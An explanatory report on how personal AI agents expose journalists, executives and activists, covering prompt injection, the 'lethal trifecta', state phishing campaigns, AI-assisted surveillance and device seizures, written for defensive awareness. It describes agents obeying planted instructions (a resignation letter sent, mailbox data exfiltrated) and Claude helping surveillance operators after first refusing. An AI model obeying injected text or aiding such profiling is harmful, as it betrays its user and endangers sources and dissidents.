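# Personal AI assistants as a way to attack executives, journalists and activists

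## Personal agents and the people who are singled out for attack

A personal agent is an AI assistant that can act in a person's accounts or on their device, for example by reading email, sending messages or posting on social media. It can send a reply that a chatbot could only draft. Some agents come built into web browsers or office software, and others are open-source programs that people install themselves.

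Anyone who owns an agent has to deal with its mistakes, but executives, journalists, activists and officials may also have to deal with an attacker. A person at risk is someone an attacker has singled out for their role, work or contacts. An agent gives the attacker another way to get into that person's private correspondence and speak in their name. Public sources describe documented attacks, product flaws found by researchers, laboratory tests, and the safeguards that vendors and security agencies offer in response. The cases include data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot, incidents with OpenClaw (an open-source assistant that works through its owner's chat apps), and false statements from trusted accounts.

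### From a request to an action

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues text and can do nothing else on its own. Ordinary software around the model supplies tools, which are small programs that do things like read a calendar or send an email. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, the combination can plan tasks, draw on data sources, keep memory and take actions.

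*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model turns the request into two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to write the email. In a typical agent, the surrounding software runs the first call and adds the calendar entries to the model's input. The model then issues the second call based on this longer input.

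By the time the agent acts, its input contains the manufacturer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched. It may also contain agent memory, the notes about the user that an agent keeps between conversations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of this "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

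To reach a mailbox, the agent needs delegated access, which is permission for a program to use an account without the owner logging in each time. The owner signs in once and agrees to a list of permissions. From then on, the program presents an access token, which is a stored digital key. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* explains that the token in Microsoft's system carries the permissions, which let the program act on behalf of the signed-in user.

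An attacker can abuse this arrangement by stealing the token. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that thieves can take tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect badly. An attacker can instead steer the agent that holds the token, so the mail provider has no strange login to notice. The password and second login step do not help, because the owner completed both when connecting the agent. The agencies describe a scenario of this kind in which the activity logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

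### Prompt injection

The usual way to steer someone else's agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions (called "planted instructions" here) in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker only has to get the text in front of the agent and does not need to fool the owner. If the owner has a public email address, one message may be enough.

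OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent in the company's own browser. An automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose, placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the planted instructions as authoritative and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the attack to train the agent to resist it.

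The software cannot simply keep the user's words apart from the stranger's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form. Databases distinguish between instructions, which they carry out, and data, which they store or look up. Developers can therefore stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass on the visitor's entry so that the database can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

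David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in this view they can only make such tricks work less often on a language model and limit the damage.

Developers have several ways to make successful prompt injection rarer. They train models to put the user's instructions first, mark outside content as data, and filter incoming text for attacks. Filtering has become harder, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), because the most effective real attacks now look more like attempts to manipulate a person than like computer commands. A filter then has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought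 general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against such attacks while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models.

Resistance has improved greatly since then. In an August 2026 post, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers made 720 prompt injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, against three Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code, and none succeeded. The tool ran in auto mode, in which software approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user.

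That is a strong result, but it is for a coding tool, not an assistant with access to a politician's inbox. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Even taking the test at face value, a success rate of zero covers only the attacks that testers tried. Removing a permission also protects against untested attacks, because no attacker can use a permission the agent lacks. Engineers call this a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software enforces the limit regardless of the AI model's output.

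### The lethal trifecta

Which permissions matter most? Willison's answer, from June 2025, is a combination of three that he named the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox or a folder of documents;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

With all three in place, planted instructions can direct the agent to look up private information and send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Security researchers call this last step exfiltration. Email supplies the first two parts, because the same inbox holds the owner's secrets and accepts mail from strangers. If the agent is also allowed to send mail, a single connected account supplies all three.

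Willison counted more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since April 2023. A later and better-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). A zero-click attack needs no mistake by the victim, such as opening a message or following a link.

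The remedy is to remove one of the trifecta's three parts. Vendors have mostly restricted the agent's ability to send data out, since an agent that cannot read private data or outside text is of little use as an assistant. This protects people only within the repaired product. Someone who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool may recreate all three parts, and neither company can prevent it.

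The trifecta is an incomplete guide for people at risk because it covers only data theft. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration involved no stolen data, and an attacker who wants to publish a false statement needs only planted instructions and an agent with permission to post. OpenAI's broader scheme covers these cases too. In it, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Exfiltration is one kind of sink, but sending a message in the user's name may do more harm to an official or a chief executive.

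### Mass crime and the chosen victim

Most people who neglect their security come to no harm in a given year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). The cost of a scalable attack grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. For example, sending the same fraudulent email to twice as many people costs a criminal very little more. Other attacks take work on each victim, so their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. One of these is spear phishing, which uses a deceptive message written for one chosen person.

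An attacker who works person by person reaches far fewer people, so they have to choose victims who are unusually valuable and whose value is visible from outside. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of security questions. The name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs takes far more effort than the information is worth.

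Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quantifies the difficulty of choosing victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit, the criminal must find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among the rest. Even a successful break-in may earn little, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, and email and social media accounts bring in little on average. Attackers once spent several hours on the journalist Matt Honan, got into a Twitter and an iTunes account and wiped several devices, but Herley doubts that anyone could have earned much from it.

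This is reassuring only if the attacker wants a profit, and Herley limits the argument to such attackers. An attacker with another motive doesn't face these obstacles. Someone who wants to know who is talking to a particular reporter already has a name, so they don't have to search a population for a victim. They also don't have to turn access into cash, because access was the aim. Email and social media accounts, which are among the least valuable to a thief, are the most valuable to this attacker, and they are also the accounts that people connect to a personal agent.

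Security agencies describe the people at risk in similar terms. The NCSC's *Cyber security high risk individuals* lists politics, academia, journalism and the law as fields in which access to sensitive information may interest a foreign state. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* adds company directors, senior public servants and prominent members of diaspora communities. Some people are of interest mainly for whom they know. An NCSC notice, which ADS Advance reprinted in *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting* (2026), mentions access to "important people" as well as to information. *SoK* (2021), a review of 85 papers on the digital safety of people at elevated risk, covers 31 populations, from activists to refugees and children, and finds ten risk factors that recur across them.

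Attackers may want a journalist's sources, an activist's protest plans, a company's negotiating position, or influence over people who trust the victim's account. NCSC New Zealand warns that attackers take the easiest route and ignore the line between work and private life, and the UK's NCSC notes that they may see personal accounts as easier targets. An agent connected to a private mailbox, where no employer's security team can see it, fits that description rather well.

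Targeted attackers are also more persistent. A mass criminal has no reason to return to someone who ignored the first message, but an attacker with one victim in mind can study that person and try a different approach next week. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate that is tolerable across millions of ordinary users may therefore be too high for someone who is singled out. Governments that want a particular person's data can also buy mercenary spyware, phone-hacking software sold by companies such as NSO Group.

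### A reporter with three permissions

A hypothetical reporter who covers corruption lets a personal agent read email, send chat messages and post publicly. This setup is not unusual. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist* lists research, interview preparation and monitoring a beat among the tasks journalists might give agents, and notes that agents often ask for access to email and calendars. The reporter's email address is public so that strangers can send tips. Each morning the reporter asks the agent to summarize the overnight mail, so it reads whatever anyone has sent.

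| Right | Ordinary use | What an intruder would gain | Who else would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Summarise new mail, find an old exchange before an interview | Names of sources, unpublished drafts, travel plans, password-reset messages | Confidential sources, and colleagues whose messages are in the mailbox |
| Send chat messages | Arrange meetings, ask a colleague for a document | The trust that contacts place in the reporter, and a way to carry stolen data out | Contacts who reply with something private, and other members of group chats |
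| Post publicly | Share a published article | A statement in the reporter's name before the reporter's whole audience | Readers who believe it, anyone it accuses, and the news organisation |

The last column is why the choice is not the reporter's alone. A source who wrote in confidence three years ago never agreed to let an agent read the message and probably does not know that one can.

The risk of granting an agent one right also depends on which others it has. An agent that could only read the mailbox, and could not even open a web page, might give the reporter a false summary if it followed planted instructions, but it could not send a source's name to anyone. Adding the right to send chat messages completes the trifecta. So does adding the right to post, since an attacker can read public posts. A reporter who lets an email-reading agent post, even if only to share articles, also gives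 an attacker a way to get information out of the mailbox.

One precaution is to have the agent ask before it sends anything. OpenAI's browser agent is designed to do this for certain consequential actions, including sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to check each request carefully. But people are not good at checking these requests. In a study that Anthropic published with its August 2026 results, summarised by Willison, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for their permission. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. A reporter who approves messages all day, on deadline, has little reason to expect to do better.

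## How attackers research and deceive a chosen person

Attackers were persuading people to give them access to their email before personal agents became common. In May and June 2025, someone deceived Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military and Russian information operations, into giving away access to several of his email accounts. Giles is a senior associate at Chatham House, a British policy institute. He shared the messages with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) reconstructs the deception from those messages. *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) describes the wider campaign as Google's investigators saw it.

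### A false invitation from the State Department

On 22 May, Giles received an email from someone who claimed to work at the US State Department and invited him to a consultation. He often gets such invitations. The sender wrote from a Gmail address but copied in four addresses at the department's domain, one of them in the sender's name. Giles could reasonably assume that a real official would speak up if something was wrong. Scott-Railton and colleagues found no evidence that the sender exists, and they think the attackers probably invented the copied addresses too.

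The researchers suggested that the attackers might have used a language model, though this was a guess based on the fluent but rather generic English. The deception would have worked the same way without a language model.

Giles replied that he was interested but might not be free on the proposed date. The sender did not press him, and the next day suggested that he register as a guest on a State Department online platform, which would also be useful for later meetings. The sender then provided instructions in a PDF with official-looking markings and a revision history. The file contained no malware for a virus scanner to detect. The two sides exchanged messages more than ten times over several weeks, and Giles later said the "unhurried pacing" had helped make the story credible.

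For the supposed registration, Giles had to create an app-specific password in his Google account and send it to the official. This is a 16-character code for older mail programs that cannot handle a second login step. Anyone who has the code can connect a mail program to the account without that step. By sending it, Giles gave the attackers access to his email while thinking he was getting access to a government system.

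He had trouble with the procedure and at first completed it on an account that was probably not the one the attackers wanted. They responded like a helpful IT department, asking for screenshots from his work and personal accounts and guiding him through the problems until he had sent them codes for several accounts.

Google eventually spotted the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the attackers' address. When Giles got his accounts back, he found a notice in the activity log about a suspicious login attempt on 4 June. He has said publicly that he expects the attackers to alter what they stole and release selected parts. Scott-Railton and colleagues consider this likely, because the suspected attackers have a long record of such operations, which often hide false statements among true ones. Even a mailbox without secrets can therefore be useful to an attacker, because the genuine messages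 make the forged ones easier to believe.

Google's investigators attribute the campaign to UNC6293, a group they consider likely to be sponsored by the Russian state. They link it only with low confidence to APT29, a better-known hacking group that investigators attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Roncone and Shields also found that Giles was one of several targets. From at least April to early June, the group approached prominent academics and critics of Russia, with instructions customised for each. A second campaign used the same trick with a Ukrainian theme. The attackers could reuse the method and much of the story, but they still had to send each victim a plausible invitation and answer their questions.

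### Why the login checks did not help

Giles logged in himself, passed every check, and then created a code that lets a program skip the second login step. That step protects an account from someone who has stolen the password, which nobody had done here. Stronger identity checks would not have stopped him from creating the code, because he was the account's owner.

Google also sends a notice to the Gmail account, the recovery address and every device signed in to the account when someone creates an app-specific password. This works well for exposing an intruder who creates one secretly, but here it would only have told Giles about something he had just done deliberately. Scott-Railton and colleagues recommended a warning on the page where users create these passwords, regular reminders that the passwords exist, and an approval step when a program first connects with a new one. The warning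 seems the most useful, since the victim would see it before the attacker received the password.

Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people at high risk, would have stopped the attack because accounts in it cannot create app-specific passwords. Giles would have had no password to send, however convincing the attackers were. Advice to be careful offers much less protection. The researchers thought even a vigilant user would have been unlikely to notice anything out of place in the messages. They do recommend checking such requests through another channel, for example by phoning the sender's workplace, which does not depend on spotting a mistake in the text.

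Attackers use these methods partly because stronger login checks, such as security keys, and better filtering have closed off some of the older ways of stealing passwords. Scott-Railton and colleagues cite an analysis by Cisco's security group Talos, which found that nearly half of the recent incidents it had handled involved an attempt to get around the second login step. Google has been phasing out access for the older programs in its business product, under a plan announced in 2019, but it still allowed the codes on personal Gmail accounts when the Citizen Lab published its findings. An expert who keeps sensitive correspondence in a private account may therefore have weaker protection there than at work.

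### The same kind of permission that an agent holds

An app-specific password gives delegated access to an account, like the access token that a personal agent holds. Giles's attackers needed weeks of conversation to get this access. Someone who uses an agent has already granted similar access to a legitimate company, so an attacker may try to influence the agent instead of deceiving its owner.

With the code, Giles's attackers could connect their own mail program and keep reading his mail until someone revoked the code. A successful prompt injection gives the attacker only what the agent can do while it follows the planted instructions. It can also fail, and well-defended agents now resist most attempts. But Giles's attackers had to prepare for him to become suspicious, ask a colleague or pick up the phone, and an agent working through the morning's mail may do none of these.

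The same group soon sought other permissions. According to an update that Roncone and Shields added in July 2025, it returned in late June to people who had answered its first messages, still posing as State Department staff. It also approached journalists. In a separate campaign, it tried to get targets to link a device it controlled to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Some targets received calendar invitations with a link to a Microsoft login page for an application the attackers controlled. People connect personal AI assistants to their accounts in much the same way, so someone who has connected several may see nothing unusual in another request.

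These attacks continued after they were made public. Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (August 2026) described Russian groups that were still using app-specific passwords, along with malware and OAuth, the standard way for an account owner to authorise another program. Paganini's *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (2026) lists researchers, academics, officials, think-tank analysts and defence staff in Europe and the United States among the targets. For these people, the list of programs and devices with access to an account deserves as much attention as the password.

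### AI in the theft of company and government mail

The Giles case offers only a stylistic hint that attackers used AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides much firmer evidence, because the company could examine what attackers had asked its Claude models to do. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what some attackers can do but not how common such attacks are.

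One case is an espionage operation that Anthropic connects with Russia. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. Google's link between APT29 and the people who deceived Giles is weak, so the two cases may have different perpetrators. But the operators in Anthropic's case got into accounts mainly by abusing the legitimate procedure for signing in on another device, which Giles's attackers were also trying by the summer of 2025.

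These operators used AI from beginning to end. It gathered information from public sources and listed people to approach. Automated workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. AI then helped to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets, some of which appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. The operators took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also took over victims' WhatsApp accounts by linking them to another device, and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way.

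This case also matters to company leaders. The operators exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They stole a development kit for a drone's vision system and used it to work out the system's design, its dependence on particular suppliers and details of an unannounced product. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. By combining hotel guest records with data from the guests' devices, they could choose their next targets, and they were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. An executive who travels can become a target through a hotel's supplier, even without making a mistake.

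Anthropic also found Iranian operators designing software to steal the access tokens that Microsoft's mail program stores on a computer. An attacker with such a token can download a mailbox without the owner having to approve anything. As far as Anthropic could tell, the operators used Claude to build and test this software, not to run live attacks with it.

### How AI changes the research stage

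Before writing a convincing message, an attacker has to find out who the target knows, what they care about and what they would consider normal. Anthropic's chapter on surveillance, which covers operations from January to July 2026, shows attackers using AI for much of this research. Many of the targets were exiles or members of diaspora communities. ECNL (2026), a European legal organisation that works on civil society, describes digital transnational repression as states or their proxies using technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders.

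In the most developed case, an operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants among people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur military units. The operator had already used other tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into structured profiles in Chinese that included signs of financial stress, separation from family and loss of ideological conviction. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region that is home to most Uyghurs. Claude then drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked whether the messages were believable. A few years ago, this would have required a translator, an analyst and someone who knew the region.

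Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The files contained birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and anything that might serve as leverage. One operator ran four streams of this work at once. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts but was now a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

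Other operators used Claude to narrow a large group of people to a short list. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A commercial surveillance project submitted posts in batches of about 25 and received each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. A local state security bureau in China profiled activists abroad and asked for details of upcoming events, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

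This matters because, according to Herley, the work required for each victim limits targeted attacks. If software does the reading, translating and drafting, that work falls, and it becomes worthwhile to research people who were previously too minor to target. The cases support this only in part. In nearly all of them, the targets belonged to communities that the same governments had pursued before. So there is good evidence that each operator can now cover more people within those communities, but little evidence yet that attackers have started targeting new kinds of victims.

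Anthropic could see what the operators asked for and what Claude produced, but it usually had to infer who the operators were and often could not see what they did with the results.

| Operation | Who ran it, in Anthropic's assessment | What Anthropic observed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiles, messages in dialect and help during live conversations | Anthropic suspects that the results went to a case officer |
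| Commercial profiling of users in Iran and the Gulf | The surveillance company S2T, or someone acting for it | Classification of posts, and more than 255 fake accounts | No evidence that the operators had used the accounts against real people |
| Daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor with Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | An automated process that handled 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Which agencies the clients belonged to |
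| Surveillance by two linked Iranian units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | The list of 39 accounts, and a browser extension that collected identities | One unit's claim to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
| Files on members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | Detailed personal files, including on 18 members of the Parliament | Whether the files reached the people who were meant to read them |

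In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) drew broader conclusions from the same cases. The anoni.net community (2026) summarised their commentary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*. The researchers argue that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that repression used to require, and that a handful of staff can now oversee repeated, partly automated reporting. They also think the results can support physical surveillance and coercion. This last point is an inference about what governments could do with the files, and the researchers note that Anthropic did not show that any of the research on targets led to a physical attack. The cases do not independently confirm one another, because they all come from one company's view of its own service.

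Google's threat researchers provide some separate evidence, drawn from its own Gemini models and from investigations of break-ins at other organisations. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance and social engineering in the last quarter of 2025. By May, Google was describing a move towards industrial-scale use of AI. The September edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, found that attackers with AI agents had stolen login details in under six hours, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. These findings make it less likely that Anthropic's cases are peculiar to Claude, but they concern attacks in general and are weaker evidence about the profiling of dissidents.

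### What the AI companies did

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case, worked on detecting similar activity, and passed information to authorities and other companies when an operation extended beyond its service. Claude had also refused some requests, including requests in the Syrian case for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale.

Claude's refusals were unreliable. When an operator in China asked for a report on people the authorities wanted to keep under control, Claude refused at first, but when the operator tried again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions. It refused the two Iranian units when they openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but often helped them with the software for it. Anthropic acknowledged these failures and said it was using them to develop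 new safeguards and train its models.

A ban also comes too late if the attacker has already built what they need. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can write a file on any phone number, and the operator had the warrant requirement for that component removed. The platform runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude to develop it further but could not switch it off.

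Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat category. According to the anoni.net community, they suggest looking for revealing combinations of tasks, such as social media monitoring together with geolocation and a search for personal vulnerabilities. This seems more promising than looking for suspicious words, because each task can be innocent on its own.

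The researchers also recommend warning the people affected. Google and Apple already notify users targeted by state-backed attackers, but an attacker can use Claude to write a file about someone who has never used it. Anthropic may have no way to contact that person, so the researchers propose warning whole communities in languages their members understand. By 8 November, the anoni.net community had found no public reply to these recommendations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

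### What a mailbox and an agent's memory would add

The surveillance operations above relied on social media, group chats, news articles, government databases and similar sources. None is a documented case of an attacker profiling a victim by questioning the victim's own agent. Anthropic mentions prompt injection against OpenClaw installations, but as one of many methods that opportunistic attackers use. Any claim about what an agent would add to a targeted profile is therefore an inference from the agent's access.

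Access to a person's mailbox would give an attacker facts in place of many guesses. The commercial project in Anthropic's report had to estimate where people lived and what they believed, and attach a confidence rating to each estimate. A person's email may contain their address, travel bookings and frank political arguments with friends. It also shows which contacts they trust and which invitations they are expecting. Giles's attackers chose a consultation because it suited his public role, but with access to his correspondence they would have known what he had arranged.

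An agent can also search and summarise what it reads. The operators who stole hundreds of gigabytes still had to extract and sort the data, even with AI to help. If planted instructions work, the victim's own assistant may do that work inside the account. A few sentences naming a journalist's source can do as much harm as a copy of the whole mailbox, so the amount of data that leaves an account is a poor measure of the damage.

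An agent's memory may hold things its owner never put in an email. People can ask an assistant about a debt, an illness, a quarrel at work or a relative they are worried about, and the agent may keep a note of it. The operator in the Syrian case wanted this kind of information and had to infer it from thousands of group chat messages. An agent's memory could already contain some of it in plain language. Deleting an old email would not necessarily remove a note the agent had made from it.

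## When the attacker controls the phone or laptop

The people who deceived Keir Giles read his mail without controlling his computer. Other attackers take over the device itself, either by infecting it remotely or by seizing it. In 2026, investigators found Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, on the phones of a student activist and a university rector in Serbia. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took a phone and two laptops. No one has reported that a personal agent was involved in either case, but both show how much an attacker can get from a device without using an agent, and which protections held.

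### Pegasus in Serbia

Serbian students began protesting against corruption in November 2024, after a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad and killed 16 people. In August 2026, twelve people asked the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, for help because their phones had shown a spyware warning. Apple sends these warnings when it has strong evidence that someone has targeted a user with mercenary spyware. According to SHARE's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026), there were at least 14 targets in all, including students, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor.

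The Citizen Lab examined an iPhone belonging to one of the students. Its investigators compare the traces that software leaves on a device with those they associate with particular kinds of spyware. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, quoted in European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026), called the matches "high-reliability indicators" of Pegasus, which the group has tracked since August 2016.

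The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the traces of infection to December 2025 and January 2026, and does not rule out further infections. The attackers used a zero-click attack through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, so the student would have noticed nothing. Pegasus lets its operator do anything the user can do, including opening notes, pictures and encrypted messages, which the phone has to decrypt to display. It can also secretly switch on the microphone and camera. The researchers believe Apple has since fixed the flaw.

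The student, Jelena Kontić, at first asked to remain unnamed, but within days she told a press conference that she was "the first victim of Pegasus in 2026". She thought the attackers might have chosen her because of her work on the movement's campaign in the villages.

On 19 October, six days before a national election, the Citizen Lab announced another infection. Its report, *Targeting Democracy* (2026), concludes "with high confidence" that someone hacked the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus that year. Đokić had supported the students and refused to help the government end their blockades. Police had already raided his offices in March and seized computers and servers, according to Smalley's *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (2026).

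A threat notification alone is weaker evidence of infection than these examinations. Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption, received one in August, but by 19 October the Citizen Lab had not established whether his phone had been infected. The group treats a notification as strong evidence of an attempt, and advises recipients to assume the attempt succeeded and get expert help at once. That advice is sensible, but it has led some news reports to count presumed infections as confirmed ones. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026), reported at least 14 infected phones in the September findings, but SHARE had confirmed three infections and presumed another eleven.

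Warnings can also arrive late. Kontić's phone showed signs of infection from December and January, and the people who received warnings contacted SHARE in August. If an attacker had months of access, a warning helps the owner limit further damage and alert their contacts, but it cannot retrieve the data the attacker has already copied.

Traces on a phone can identify the spyware without revealing who operated it. NSO sells Pegasus only to states and their agencies, and Smalley writes that the Serbian authorities have used it against opponents for some time. They have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. The targets' political roles and the timing before elections make a state operator plausible, but this evidence is circumstantial.

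Two of the three infections that SHARE confirmed involved a different program, NoviSpy, which someone has to install by hand. Police had confiscated one of these phones when they brought its owner in for questioning. SHARE examined the other after a television channel disclosed private messages from it. According to SHARE Foundation, an earlier investigation, in 2024, found that the authorities used a Cellebrite forensic tool donated by Norway to get NoviSpy onto confiscated phones. That version sent its data to a server at an address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency. Someone who gets a phone back from the police therefore has reason to have it checked before reconnecting any accounts, including those an agent uses.

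### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

The FBI came to Natanson's home at 6:05 a.m. on 14 January 2026 as part of its investigation of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom prosecutors accuse of giving her classified information. Agents reportedly told her she was not the target. The Justice Department had never before raided a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026).

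According to Magistrate Judge William Porter's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 24 February 2026), the agents took two laptops, a mobile phone, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch. Porter had limited the warrant to records received from or relating to Perez-Lugones since October 2025, but the devices held far more. Over 11 months, Natanson had built a network of almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 government agencies, and she received dozens of tips a day, sometimes more than 100. Most sources wrote to her on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she used on her phone and computer. The government conceded that it had probable cause to obtain only a small fraction of what it had seized.

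Investigators had mixed success opening the devices. Agents found the iPhone switched on and charging, and its display showed that it was in Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple security setting. Schneier's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* quotes a government filing: "Because the iPhone was in Lockdown mode, CART could not extract that device." CART is the FBI's Computer Analysis Response Team, which examines seized equipment.

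Agents got into one of Natanson's laptops, a MacBook Pro, much more easily than her iPhone. The warrant allowed them to unlock devices with her fingerprint, and they had her open the laptop that way, according to Particle.news' *FBI Says Lockdown Mode Thwarted Access to Washington Post Reporter's iPhone*. They had not yet made a full copy of its storage when the government described the search in late January, but an unlocked laptop can reveal a great deal on its screen. If Natanson's Signal conversations were available on that computer, as they were on one she used for work, the FBI's inability to get into her iPhone protected them only in part.

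A fingerprint reader is convenient because the owner doesn't have to remember a passcode, but this also means someone else can unlock the device by pressing the owner's finger to it. Turning off fingerprint unlocking removes this weakness. So does shutting down an Apple laptop completely when it is not in use, because it requires the password after a restart.

The filing is better evidence about the first two weeks than about the phone's long-term security. The government wrote it to oppose returning the devices, so it had some interest in saying it needed more time, but little reason to invent a failure. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn't Get into WaPo Reporter's iPhone Because It Had Lockdown Mode* qualifies the failure with "at least for now", because the FBI might try other techniques. The court's *Order* (2026) of 9 April allowed FBI examiners who had no connection with the investigation to finish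 processing the devices. Its *Order* (2026) of 26 May approved manual work on the watch and found that the recorder could go back to Natanson, but did not mention the iPhone.

Even if nobody can open a phone, copies of its conversations may exist elsewhere. Investigators had already read Signal messages between Natanson and Perez-Lugones on the contractor's phone. The two had set their messages to disappear after a day, and the court counted this among the grounds for the warrant because evidence might be lost. On the day of the search, the government also subpoenaed the Washington Post for much the same information. Investigators thus sought evidence from the contractor, the reporter and her employer, and could also have sought it from an AI company if one had stored the reporter's conversations.

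Courts provided the remaining protection. On 21 January, Porter ordered the government to preserve the material without reviewing it. A month later, he decided that the court would sort the files, saying that letting a separate government team do it would leave the "government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". He also criticised prosecutors for failing to mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980. This US law restricts searches for material that people hold in order to publish, and favours subpoenas, which the recipient can contest before handing anything over. Porter wrote that he might have refused the warrant if he had known about the law.

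Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the decision on 4 May in the same court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He estimated that a handful of files might be relevant, compared with more than a thousand that were not. The devices also held Natanson's correspondence with lawyers and a doctor, and the government did not dispute this. The court began its own review on 18 May.

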